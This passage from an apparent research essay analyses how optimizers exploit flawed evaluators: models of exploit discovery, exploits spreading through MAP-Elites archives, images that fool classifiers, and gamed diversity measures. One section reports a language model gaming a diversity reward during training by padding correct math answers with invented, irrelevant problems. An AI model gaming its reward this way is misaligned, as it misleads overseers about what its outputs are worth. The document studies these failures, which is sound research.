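| Mechanisms found after 10,000 evaluations | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

After 1,000 evaluations, guided search has almost certainly found the strongest mechanism. The probability that it has found any given one of the other three is about 0.18 (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰), so the expected total is about 1.5 mechanisms (1 + 3 × 0.18). Spread search has found each of the four with a probability above 0.99.

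On a smooth slope, guided search finds its first exploit sooner than spread search and produces twice as many exploiting candidates, but it finds fewer than half as many mechanisms. It leads in mechanisms only for about the first 50 evaluations. On a deceptive slope, spread search is ahead on all of these measures, because it still takes about 50 evaluations to find its first exploit. The gap in mechanisms narrows as the budget grows. By 10,000 evaluations, guided search has found most of what spread search found in 1,000, so in this model the main benefit of spreading is finding mechanisms earlier.

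These results depend on the assumed probability of 0.005. If spread search had only a 0.0005 chance per evaluation of showing each mechanism, it would find about as many mechanisms in 1,000 evaluations as guided search on the smooth slope, and would take about 500 evaluations to find its first exploit. The probabilities could easily be that low for a search that divides its budget among thousands of cells, or that rarely refines a solution long enough to trigger a fault. Only measurements on real evaluators can show which case is typical.

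The equal probabilities are also a simplification, because in software a few bugs are easy to trigger and many are very rare. If each mechanism is half as likely as the one before it, doubling the budget adds about one mechanism, however large the budget already is, until the mechanisms run out. Böhme and Falk found this pattern in tests of almost 300 open-source programs, where each doubling of computing power added a roughly constant number of discoveries or fewer. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling recorded times and assumed that all machines share finds instantly, so real searches probably need more computing power to make the same discoveries.

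If evaluators have a similar mix of common and rare faults, a larger budget adds few mechanisms, but a search that makes the rare ones more likely to be found could add many more. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher quoted by Böhme and Falk, made this point about fuzzers, arguing that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude.

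### Where the assumptions fail

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* derives the same kind of formula and states its conditions. The product, the fuzzer and the definition of a distinct bug must stay the same during the test. No bug may be so common that, for example, more than a tenth of the inputs trigger it. The chance of a discovery must depend only slightly, or not at all, on earlier results.

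Evolutionary searches break the last condition by design, because a guided search that finds an exploit outscoring everything else breeds from it. If half of all later candidates inherited the fault, guided search in the first case would produce nearly 500 exploits in 1,000 evaluations instead of 41. It would also be less likely to find the other mechanisms, because fewer candidates would descend from ordinary solutions. The model's estimates for guided search therefore tend to be too low for exploits and too high for distinct mechanisms.

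Novelty search can depart from the model in the opposite direction. As the archive fills with one exploit's behaviors, those behaviors become less novel and the search moves to others, so it may find new mechanisms sooner than fixed probabilities predict. In MAP-Elites, the offspring of an exploiting elite can take over other niches, which increases the number of niches holding an exploit without adding a mechanism.

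Böhme's experiments show how large such errors can be. The fuzzer AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates it further. After ten minutes on an image library, it had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted that it would reach 71.7 percent by fifteen minutes, but it reached 83.3 percent. From one hour onward, the predictions were within about one percentage point. An optimizer can make the same kind of jump when it finds a solution that leads to a new group of solutions.

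The candidates in a run are not independent draws either, because offspring resemble their parents. A thousand relatives of one robot explore less than a thousand unrelated robots, and a whole run can miss a mechanism because its first candidates started in the wrong place. Only one of the three Q\*bert training runs ended with a network that used the blinking-platform bug. Researchers comparing search methods therefore need many separate runs of each and should treat the run, not the candidate, as the unit of evidence.

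The model also presupposes a complete list of mechanisms, which a designer never has. Repairs can even reveal new ones, as when the corrected energy model for carbon atoms let the search reach a second flaw. Böhme borrows a partial remedy from ecology, which is to estimate what remains unseen from the species seen only once or twice. Suppose a designer examines 1,000 candidates and finds five mechanisms, of which two appear once and one appears twice:

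- The probability that the next candidate shows a new mechanism is roughly the number seen once divided by the number of candidates, here 2 / 1,000, or 0.002. This is the Good-Turing estimate.
- The number of mechanisms still unseen is roughly the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice, here 4 / 2, or 2. This is the Chao1 estimate, and it brings the total to seven.

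In Böhme's test on the image library, AFL found 4,944 distinct paths through the code in 12 hours. The Chao1 estimate put this at 78 percent of all the paths AFL could find, or a total of about 6,400. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was too high, but it correctly indicated that many paths remained. With only a handful of mechanisms, the estimates would be much rougher. They also cover only what the same search could eventually reach, so even if the estimate for guided search were zero remaining flaws, a more varied search might still find some.

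### What novelty search samples

The spread search in the model shows every mechanism equally often. Real diversity methods only approximate this, and they do so for behaviors rather than mechanisms. In *Novelty search*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behavior space. It cannot sample that space directly, because it can only mutate genomes, and the relation between genomes and behaviors is complex. Some behaviors arise from many genomes and others from very few, and selection for novelty gradually compensates for this.

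This theory gives a way to estimate the probabilities in the model. If the behavior space is divided into 100 equal regions and a fault is the only way to reach two of them, 2 percent of candidates use the fault under uniform sampling of the regions, even when only one random genome in 10,000 does. The average wait for a candidate that uses the fault drops from 10,000 evaluations to 50.

The benefit disappears when the descriptor can't distinguish the exploit from ordinary behavior. Suppose a fault lets a robot pass through a wall, but the descriptor records only where the robot stops, and other robots reach the same places by going around. If the fault accounts for one in 1,000 of the robots that stop in each of ten regions, then each sample drawn uniformly across 100 regions has a 10/100 × 1/1,000 chance of showing the fault, or one in 10,000. Novelty search doesn't favor these robots either,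 because the descriptor doesn't record their route.

Doncieux and colleagues tested part of this picture in 2020 on a simulated maze and a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball. After novelty search had visited every region, it kept returning to those it had sampled least. Its offspring covered the possible outcomes more fully and more evenly than offspring produced under fitness-guided or random selection. When they restarted the population but froze the set of earlier behaviors used to calculate novelty, coverage and evenness stayed low. The even sampling therefore depends on constantly updating that set.

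Doncieux and colleagues also explain why novelty search can fail when solutions are fragile, as in two-legged walking or mazes with narrow corridors. Selection favors offspring that land far from their parents, but in such tasks most of those offspring fall over or hit a wall. A promising individual may disappear from the population before it has had enough offspring for one to succeed. Exploits that need precise timing are likely to be fragile in the same way. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that MAP-Elites may avoid the problem, because an elite stays in its cell until something better replaces it.

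Salehi and colleagues show that the sampling can be far from uniform even in a tiny example. Their behavior space is a spiral, and the search starts at one point on it. Neighboring turns of the spiral are close in straight-line distance but far apart for a search that moves along the curve. Their mutations also led outward more often than inward. In 20 runs without an archive, novelty search stayed mostly near the outer edge. It covered the whole spiral only when both the distance measure and the mutations were corrected. Without both corrections, the search would rarely have found an exploit near the center.

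A large archive also solved the problem, because it made the outer turns less novel and pushed the search back inward. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small, and reliable coverage required more than 1,000. A MAP-Elites-style grid did not fill the spiral in the available time, even when the search could pick parents from any cell. Salehi and colleagues caution that this may be specific to a space with only one route between any two points.

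Uniform sampling is also a doubtful assumption when a small change to a solution can greatly change its behavior. Chenu, Perrin and colleagues (2021) found in *Selection-Expansion* that searches for diversity explore well when similar controllers lead to similar outcomes, and otherwise depend on hand-chosen rules for filtering candidates. Simulator exploits often involve large jumps in behavior. For example, moving a foot slightly below the floor can throw a robot across the room. The theory is probably least reliable near this type of fault. Novelty search would give the first thrown robot a high score, but slightly altered copies of its controller might not reproduce the throw.

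### Many objectives instead of diversity pressure

A third option, besides guided and spread search, is to optimize several objectives at once. Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity*, object that researchers usually compare quality-diversity search with single-objective search, which has less information. A single score adds up several partial achievements and discards the details, while a behavior descriptor preserves some of them. In a maze, the search could instead treat the horizontal distance to the goal, the vertical distance, the total distance travelled and the number of turns as four objectives. A robot that matched the goal's horizontal position could then survive despite a poor vertical position, so different robots would survive for different reasons without any rule that rewards difference.

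Boldi and Spector made this argument and proposed fair comparisons, but ran no experiments. Boldi and colleagues then tested the idea with lexicase selection. To pick each parent, this method puts the objectives in random order and keeps only the candidates that are best on the first objective, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate remains or the objectives run out.

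One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The ordinary score counts the squares visited before the first mistake. The researchers split it by region of the board into 4, 16 or 64 partial scores, each used as a separate objective. With the same number of evaluations and ten runs per method, the versions with 16 and 64 objectives found longer tours than MAP-Elites. On a deceptive maze, the versions with many objectives found the best solution sooner than MAP-Elites and had higher QD-scores, although their selection rule doesn't use the MAP-Elites grid.

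The result weakens the claim that overcoming deception requires diversity pressure, but it depends on how the researchers split the score. In the mazes, they split it by the robot's location, and MAP-Elites used the robot's final location as its descriptor. The objectives therefore already contained much of the information that defines diversity on the MAP-Elites grid. In the maze that rewards low energy use, splitting by location again did well, but splitting by time produced much less exploration. Boldi and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity methods generally explore better when the task is not deceptive.

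Neither paper counts exploits, but lexicase selection could preserve them too. Suppose a scoring bug in one quarter of the chessboard gives a tour all 16 of that quarter's points for a single move, after which the tour ends. A legitimate tour that visits 10 squares in each quarter scores 40, so single-objective search selects it over the exploit. Lexicase selection with four objectives selects the exploit whenever the faulty quarter comes first, which is one time in four. Splitting a score can therefore preserve an exploit that is too weak to win on the total. If a search under diversity pressure finds more mechanisms than single-objective search, the diversity rule may not be the cause. Including many-objective search with the same information in the comparison would help isolate the rule's effect.

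## How an archive copies one exploit into many niches

A quality-diversity search breeds from the solutions it keeps, so a single exploit can spread from niche to niche.

### One exploit's path through the archive

Suppose MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found in each cell of a grid, is searching for robots that travel far. The grid's dimensions are height and mass. One medium-sized robot starts with a foot below the floor, and the physics software throws it 5 metres. The exploit can then spread in these steps:

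1. The thrown robot outscores the best walker in its cell and replaces it.
2. MAP-Elites picks parents from the occupied cells with equal probability, so it eventually picks the thrown robot and mutates a copy.
3. The copy has a shorter body, but its foot still starts below the floor. It belongs to a different cell, and the software throws it too.
4. MAP-Elites compares the copy only with the elite of its new cell. That elite may be the best short walker that any search could find, but it covers 2 metres and the copy covers 5, so the copy replaces it.
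5. The archive now holds two thrown robots, and the chance that the next parent is one of them has doubled.

The third step works only if the flaw survives a mutation that changes the robot's descriptor. If the mutation lifts the foot above the floor, the child loses the flaw. A child whose height and mass barely change stays in its parent's cell and can at most replace the parent. Archives of programs written by language models can spread a flaw in the same way, since a rewritten program may keep its parent's shortcut.

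Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites across their neural-network map, and all four came from the same random starting network. Nothing suggests that these elites were exploits, but descendants would inherit a flaw like any other trait.

### A worked example

Take an archive of 100 cells, all occupied, in which one cell holds an exploit. Assume that half of an exploit's children are exploits, that each child lands in a random cell, and that an exploit always beats an honest elite. Let x be the share of cells that hold an exploit. In one evaluation, MAP-Elites picks an exploiting parent with probability x. The child is an exploit half of the time, and it lands in an honest cell with probability 1 − x. Each success converts one cell in 100, so on average x grows per evaluation by

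0.5 × x × (1 − x) / 100

At the start, x is 0.01, and the archive gains about one exploited cell per 200 evaluations. When x is 0.5, it gains one every 8 evaluations. If we treat the growth as smooth, x after t evaluations is 1 / (1 + 99e^(−0.005t)), so x reaches 0.5 after ln(99) / 0.005, or about 920, evaluations.

Runs vary, mostly because of early luck. The second exploited cell may appear after 20 evaluations or after 600. Summing the average waits between exploited cells gives about 1,030 evaluations to reach 50 of them, slightly more than the smooth formula gives.

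Now suppose the flaw works in only 20 of the 100 cells, perhaps because the software can throw only light robots. An exploiting child that lands in any other cell loses to the non-exploiting elite there. Growth per evaluation becomes 0.5 × x × (0.2 − x) / 100, which falls to zero when x is 0.2, so the exploit stops spreading at 20 cells. It takes about 2,940 evaluations to reach the first 10.

The table shows both cases, assuming that each honest elite scores 10 and each exploit 15. For the case in which the flaw works everywhere, it gives the QD-score, which is the sum of all the elites' scores.

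| Evaluations | Exploited cells, flaw works in all 100 | QD-score | Honest elites' part of QD-score | Exploited cells, flaw works in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,005 | 990 | 1 |
| 500 | 11 | 1,055 | 890 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1,300 | 400 | 3 |
| 1,500 | 95 | 1,475 | 50 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 0 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 0 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 0 | 20 |

When the flaw works in every niche, robots that exploit it replace all the honest ones. The QD-score rises by half and coverage stays at 100 percent, so a researcher who compared searches by these measures would prefer the one that had lost every honest solution. MAP-Elites discards each elite it replaces, so the honest designs are gone unless the researcher kept a log.

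When the flaw works in 20 cells, the final QD-score is 1,100 and 80 honest elites remain. An archive of 100 honest elites scoring 11 each would have the same QD-score.

Where the children land affects how fast the exploit spreads, but not its ceiling of 20 cells, which depends on where the flaw works. If every exploiting child landed among those 20 cells, the exploit would hold 10 of them after about 590 evaluations. Even after filling all 20, it would keep using up the evaluation budget, because one parent in five would be an exploit and one evaluation in ten would produce another.

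Assuming that children land in random cells probably overstates how fast exploits spread, since offspring usually land near their parents. None of the elites that Mouret and Clune sampled came from a parent more than halfway across the map. Suppose children land only in one of the four adjacent cells and exploits fill a block of 5 × 5 cells in the middle of the map. Only 20 of the 100 possible moves from those cells lead to an honest cell. With random landing, 75 of every 100 exploiting children would land in an honest cell.

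### Choices that speed or slow the spread

Choosing parents uniformly slows an exploit's spread at first, because its chance of being chosen depends on how many cells it occupies, not on its score.

Some versions of MAP-Elites instead favor parents whose offspring recently improved the archive. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) gives each niche a counter that starts at 10 and sets its relative chance of selection. The counter drops when an offspring of the niche's elite displaces nothing. When an offspring displaces another elite, the counters of the parent's niche and the niche it took over return to 10. This rule saves effort on unproductive niches, but it would also favor a spreading exploit. If the counters of 99 honest niches had fallen to 1 while the exploit's stood at 10, the algorithm would pick the exploit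 about 9 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent under uniform selection.

*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) builds selection by improvement into an algorithm called CMA-ME. The algorithm runs several small searches, called emitters, each of which draws candidates from a cloud of settings around a moving center. An improvement emitter ranks only the candidates that improve the archive. Those that filled an empty cell come first, ordered by score, followed by those that beat an existing elite, ordered by margin. The emitter then moves its cloud toward the top-ranked candidates.

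Suppose a batch in a full archive contains two robots that don't use the exploit and beat their cells' elites by 0.2 and 0.4, and a thrown robot that beats its cell's elite by 5. The thrown robot ranks first, the cloud moves toward it, and the next batch probably contains more thrown robots. Once all the cells within reach hold exploits with similar scores, the margins shrink. If a whole batch brings no improvement, the emitter restarts from a random elite, which is likely to be another exploit if the exploit has already spread widely. In a sparsely filled archive, the ranking works against the exploit, because any robot that fills an empty cell outranks an exploit that displaces an elite.

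CMA-ME more than doubled MAP-Elites' QD-score in tests on the card game Hearthstone. If the score were flawed, CMA-ME would probably be just as efficient at spreading solutions that exploit the flaw. Fontaine and colleagues also describe an emitter that ranks candidates by how far they move in a random direction of the behavior space, so a high-scoring exploit gets no advantage in the ranking. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (2020) combines CMA-ME's emitters with ordinary random selection, and the mix would affect how fast an exploit spreads.

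CMA-MAE, a successor to CMA-ME, compares each candidate with a threshold for its cell instead of the elite's score. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) explains that a learning rate controls how the threshold changes. At a rate of zero, the threshold never moves and candidates compete on raw score. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets* (2025) used a rate of 0.01 and a starting threshold of 0, so an exploit that scores 15 beats an untouched cell's threshold by 15. The threshold then rises to 0.15, and an equally good exploit in the same cell still beats it by 14.85. In CMA-ME, the second exploit's margin would be zero. A low rate therefore lets an emitter stay near an exploit much longer.

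Other algorithms let one child enter several cells. In *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023), each cell stands for a different subset of objectives, and every child competes for every cell. An exploit that helps on many objectives could take many cells in one evaluation.

Local competition protects honest solutions for a while. A tall thrown robot cannot displace a short walker until a short thrown robot appears. Local competition also preserves weak exploits. If honest elites score between 2 and 10, an exploit that scores 6 would soon die out in a search for the highest score, but in MAP-Elites it could take the cells whose elites score less than 6.

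Mouret and Clune contrast this with MOLE, an earlier algorithm that rewards distance from other solutions but makes all solutions compete on one performance measure. A few strong solutions dominate that measure, so a strong exploit could crowd out moderately good legitimate solutions without reaching their niches. Novelty search with local competition lies between the two. The first exploit in a region could beat all 15 of its nearest neighbors, which gives it a local score of 15. Once its neighbors use the same exploit and perform about as well, its score falls to about 7, so the exploit loses part of its advantage as it spreads. MAP-Elites with uniform choice does not reduce an exploit's advantage in this way.

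Designers can divide a search into separate populations that occasionally exchange members, called migration. Suppose ten populations hold 10 cells each and one child in 50 migrates. Once an exploit fills one population, 10 percent of parents carry it and 5 percent of children inherit it, so a migrant carrying the exploit leaves about once per 1,000 evaluations. Without migration, the exploit would stay in its 10 cells. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) uses a grid of terrains with creatures that walk through them, and solutions in adjacent squares serve as starting points for harder terrains. A creature that moves through a simulator fault could spread between terrains when it is reused as a starting point.

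### Images that fooled a classifier

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes the clearest recorded case, in which MAP-Elites evolved pictures. The evaluator was an image classifier, a neural network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labeled photographs to assign a confidence to each of 1,000 kinds of object. Each kind of object was a niche, and a picture's score in that niche was the classifier's confidence that it showed that object. A new picture became the champion of every niche in which it beat the previous best.

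The researchers hoped for recognizable pictures, but most looked like static or abstract patterns, even though the classifier was often almost certain of the label. They represented pictures in two ways. In one, the search changed pixel values directly. In the other, a small evolved network computed each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. They also tested both versions on a simpler network that recognizes handwritten digits.

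| Classifier | Pictures described by | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | pixel values | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | pattern network | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | pixel values | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | pattern network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, the ImageNet classifier's median confidence was 60.3 percent on 50,000 real photographs and 86.7 percent on the ones it labeled correctly. Even the pixel version of the search reached at least 99 percent confidence in 45 classes. The choice of image description determined how the search could alter pictures, and therefore how many niches the exploit could occupy within the budget.

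The lizard and dog classes show copying. Within a run, one type of picture got high confidence for three kinds of lizard, and another type did so for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the resemblance within each group to the pictures' common descent. In a different run, a different type of picture filled the same classes, so the classifier had more than one weakness for each.

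The copying had a limit, because the classifier's confidences for one picture add up to 100 percent. A picture that scores 99 percent as a starfish can score at most 1 percent as anything else. To score highly in another class, a descendant had to acquire features of that class, such as the red stitching in the baseball picture. This helps explain why the pictures were so varied. They share a general weakness, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the network learning to separate the classes and giving high confidence to regions of image space far from any real photograph. Correcting the classifier's response to one picture's features would not have removed the other exploits.

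Nguyen and colleagues also fooled the classifier without diversity pressure. They state that evolving pictures for one class at a time gave the same result, though they did not publish the data, and that MAP-Elites needed less computing. They also skipped evolution and changed pixels directly in the direction that raised the classifier's confidence, which produced mostly unrecognizable pictures with 99.99 percent confidence. The advantage of MAP-Elites was that it found exploits for most of 1,000 classes in a single run.

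Three further tests measured how much the exploits depended on one classifier. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to about 64 percent of the pictures, but only 6 percent received at least 99 percent confidence from both. When the score was the average confidence of three different networks, evolution still reached 90 percent in 231 classes. When the researchers added 9,000 fooling pictures to the training data as a separate class and evolved new pictures against the retrained network, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. Fifteen rounds of similar retraining did not protect the digit classifier.

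The ImageNet repair may have been too broad. The retrained network had not been trained on images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed images with the same kind of pattern network. It assigned 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images to the new class, so it had partly learned to reject a style.

### Innovation engines and goal switching

In a follow-up, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed the innovation engine, which combines a search that collects varied solutions with a neural network that identifies interesting differences. Their first version again used the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the classifier's confidence. According to Lehman, Risi and Clune, many of its pictures resembled creative depictions of real objects. A picture could therefore receive high confidence without being an exploit, so the median figures do not measure exploit coverage.

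*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out that in these early systems one network supplied both the niches and the score. A weakness in that network can therefore both place a picture in a niche and give it a high score there.

The follow-up also measured goal switching, in which a new champion of one class is the offspring of another class's champion. Exploits spread between niches only through such switches. In the image experiments, 17.9 percent of new champions were offspring of another class's champion. *Cultivating Open-Earedness with Sound Objects discovered by Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (2024) applied the idea to sounds, using a sound classifier, and found an average of 21.7 switches among 34.3 new champions per class, or 63.2 percent. These rates are upper bounds on the share of new champions that were exploits copied from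 another class, because they also count honest solutions.

The evidence is mixed on whether the switching raises scores. Mouret and Clune report that in the follow-up, MAP-Elites found higher-scoring solutions in each class than separate searches did. In the sound experiments, separate runs on ten classes scored about as well as the archive, but they varied more from run to run and produced more complex solutions.

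### Later work on evolved images

Lehman, Risi and Clune extended the method to three-dimensional objects and made the evaluator harder to fool by showing a newer classifier six views of each object and multiplying its confidences. An object that scores 0.99 in five views and 0.01 in the sixth gets less than 0.01 overall. People tended to recognize the evolved objects that the classifier was more confident about. The researchers still expected the classifier to use superficial cues, such as a blue background for fish, and they let the background color evolve.

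The year after the paper appeared, Nautilus reported that several computer scientists were working on the problem of fooling images but had not found a fix, and Clune told the magazine that he doubted anyone understood the cause well. Using a different kind of judge does not necessarily produce the results humans get. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with large models that process images and text in place of the human users, and the pictures differed clearly from those that people had bred.

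## Exploits of the diversity measure itself

An exploit spreads through an archive because it has a high score. Diversity pressure gives the search a second target, to differ from earlier solutions, and an optimizer can exploit that target too.

Designers choose a behavior descriptor to stand for a kind of variety they care about. If they want walking robots that rely on different legs, they may record how long each foot touches the ground. They may record where a robot stops to find different routes through a maze, or measure the distance between a language model's texts to find different ideas. Each measurement is only an indirect sign of the variety, and the search keeps any solution that produces that sign, as in a hockey study where goals occurred without a recorded shot.

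Solutions that exploit the descriptor face little competition, because an unusual descriptor value can put them in an empty cell however badly they score. A solution that exploits the score has to beat the current elite if its cell is occupied.

### A robot that walks with its feet in the air

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage in under two minutes. They first ran MAP-Elites in a physics simulator to build a map of many different gaits. When the real robot lost a leg or a motor, it tried promising gaits from the map until one worked well enough.

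The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers specified each gait. The score was walking speed. The descriptor was the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground. Each share could be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, which makes 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. A run evaluated 40 million gaits in about two weeks on one multi-core computer and stored about 13,000 of them, filling roughly 83 percent of the cells.

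One cell requires all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this cell impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites filled it. The video showed a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulation ignored contact in the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not disqualify it. A robot lying motionless on its back would also have qualified. But MAP-Elites keeps the fastest solution in each cell, so it would have replaced that robot with any qualifying one that moved.

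Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among unexpected but valid solutions, separately from simulator bugs and badly chosen scores. The robot obeys the simulated physics, moves forward and keeps its feet off the ground. But Cully and colleagues introduce foot contact to describe how much each leg is involved in a gait, and during the elbow walk the descriptor is zero for all six legs even though they carry the whole robot.

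This mismatch could matter when the robot is damaged. In one example, the robot had lost its middle left leg, and some of the fast gaits that still worked were in the part of the map where that leg touched the ground least. Low contact is a useful guide only if it means the gait hardly uses the leg. A gait that pushes off with that leg's elbow would also register low contact, but it would fail without the leg.

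The recovery procedure limits the harm. The robot tests each gait before adopting it, and if the gait does badly, it lowers its performance estimates for that gait and nearby gaits in the map. Recovery took a median of eight trials in the four conditions with structural damage, so one misleading entry would probably waste a trial or two. Cully and colleagues also built maps with other descriptors, including random sets of six from 63 candidates, and the recovery results were qualitatively the same. They wanted a broad repertoire of working gaits, and the elbow walk belongs in it, so it is better described as a discovery, though it revealed a flaw in the descriptor.

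### Language-model answers padded to look different

In the case of language models, there is less doubt that the optimizer found an exploit. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers, but this tends to make the answers more alike. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, tried to prevent this by rewarding variety during training. For each prompt *x*, the model writes *k* answers, y₁ to yₖ, and training raises the average of

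r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, yₖ) + α log det(L) − β KL

Here r is the reward for a single answer, and KL is a penalty for drifting from the original model. The constants α and β weight diversity and the penalty, respectively. L is a table of similarities between the answers. A separate neural network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as an arrow of length one. Each entry in L is the dot product of two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

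The determinant det(L) is the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span. For two answers with similarity *s*, it equals 1 − s². Identical answers give 0, a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of the table. They also credit each answer only with what it adds to the group. With four answers per prompt and α equal to 1, the bonus for each answer is about 0.22 if all four are identical and 0.69 if they have nothing in common.

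The exploit appeared on a set of math word problems when the reward depended only on the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem first and then add irrelevant text. One problem asked how many coins Gretchen has in total if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins. The model correctly answered 110, then posed an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and started to solve it.

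The model received no penalty for the padding, because the checker evaluated only the answer to the original problem. But the embedding represented the entire text, so different padding made four copies of the same solution look different.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and answer embeddings, so that unrelated text would earn less. The model exploited this too. Asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days, it correctly answered 5, then invented a problem about Bobby's dog, which is on a diet and needs a walk after every meal. The added text shared a name and a style with the prompt but was irrelevant to the question. The relevance weighting had the same weakness as the original measure, since embedding similarity is only a proxy for relevance.

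The padding stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored the quality of the whole response. They give one example of each exploit, which shows that both are possible, but they don't report how often either occurred. They also note that needing a reward model limits the method, because training on reasoning tasks commonly relies on checking the final answer.

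Some evidence suggests that the variety under the reward model was real. Given ten attempts per problem, the model trained for diversity solved 91.2 percent of the math problems, and a model trained on reward alone solved 87.9 percent. On a single attempt the two were about equal, at 76.3 and 76.8 percent. Padding cannot raise the ten-attempt figure, because irrelevant text does not make a wrong answer right.

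Variety in wording is a weaker sign. One rival method in the same comparison produced answers in which 86 percent of four-word sequences were unique, compared with 42 percent for Chen and colleagues' method. But the rival method solved only 80.4 percent of the problems in ten attempts, fewer than the model trained without a reward for diversity.

### When the formula for variety is at fault

Padding exploits the embedding, but a search can also exploit the formula that combines distances. Chen and colleagues compared the determinant with a simpler measure, the average distance between pairs of answers. They asked models to recommend a city to visit and sampled each model 100 times. The model trained on reward alone recommended Tokyo 97 times. The model trained with average distance recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The model trained with the determinant named 11 cities, but it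 recommended Budapest 45 times.

Average distance favors two clusters over an even spread. For example, if four answers are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, the average distance between pairs is 0.56. If two sit at each end, it rises to 0.67, although there are now only two different answers. The determinant does not reward this arrangement because it is zero when any two answers are identical. Novelty search is also partly protected because it measures distance only to the nearest neighbors, which are very close for an answer in a tight cluster.

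### Readings that depend on luck

In the cases so far, the descriptor was measured correctly but did not mean what the designer intended. The measurement can also be wrong. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat et al., 2023) studies tasks where the same solution gives different results each time, for example because sensors are noisy or joints are loose. Quality-diversity algorithms that ignore this can produce "illusory" archives, in which many solutions have the wrong score or sit in the wrong cell.

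Suppose a robot stops 5 metres from its starting point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a cell begins at 7 metres. A single run reaches the cell about 2.3 percent of the time, but if the search produces 100 such robots, the chance that at least one enters the cell is about 90 percent. The archive then appears to contain a robot that travels 7 metres, although that robot would usually stop near 5 if rerun. Standard MAP-Elites does not rerun its elites, so the robot stays in the cell until a higher-scoring one replaces it.

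Offspring may inherit erratic behavior, though they cannot inherit a lucky run. If a robot's standard deviation is 2 metres instead of 1, it reaches the 7-metre cell about 16 percent of the time, seven times as often. The search can come to favor unreliable robots because they visit more cells.

Grillotti and colleagues address this problem by running each solution many times and assigning it to the cell that contains its average descriptor. Their algorithm then adjusts the solution so that it lands in that cell more reliably. A trial that ends inside the cell gets its ordinary score, while one that ends outside gets less than the lowest possible score, with a penalty that grows with the distance from the cell's center. They report that this improves the quality and coverage of any given archive by at least 50 percent.

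Rerunning a solution would not expose a simulator fault that occurs every time. If the descriptor is a robot's final position, a fault that throws robots through a wall could place them in cells that no legitimate robot can reach. Small differences in the throw would fill different cells, so coverage would rise even though the search had found only one trick. This effect follows from how archives work, but I found no reported example. The simulator bugs in Lehman and colleagues' collection raised scores, and none is reported to have inflated coverage.

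The fault could also distort comparisons with other searches, because Mouret and Clune's coverage measure counts every cell that any run has filled as fillable. Suppose legitimate robots can reach 60 cells, and one faulty run reaches another 20. The coverage of a search that filled all 60 legitimate cells would fall from 100 to 75 percent because of a fault it never used.

### Curiosity and unpredictable noise

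Some searches reward unfamiliar events instead of using a descriptor. Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, train a neural network to predict what a simulated robot will observe next from what it observes now and the action it takes. The curiosity reward is the size of the prediction error:

reward = (η / 2) × ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖

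The constant η sets the size of the reward, and the network compares compressed versions of the observations. As the network trains on familiar events, its errors shrink, so the reward for repeating those events disappears and the search moves on to others.

This reasoning assumes that every event becomes predictable with practice. Suppose a maze contains a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so a robot that watches the screen earns the same reward on its thousandth visit as on its tenth, while the reward for exploring the corridors falls to zero. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static.

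The compression offers some protection. Le Tolguenec and colleagues train it partly by having another network infer the robot's action from the observations before and after it. Information that doesn't help identify the action, such as static on a distant screen, can therefore drop out. This probably works less well if the robot's own action triggers the noise, such as by pulling a lever that rolls a die.

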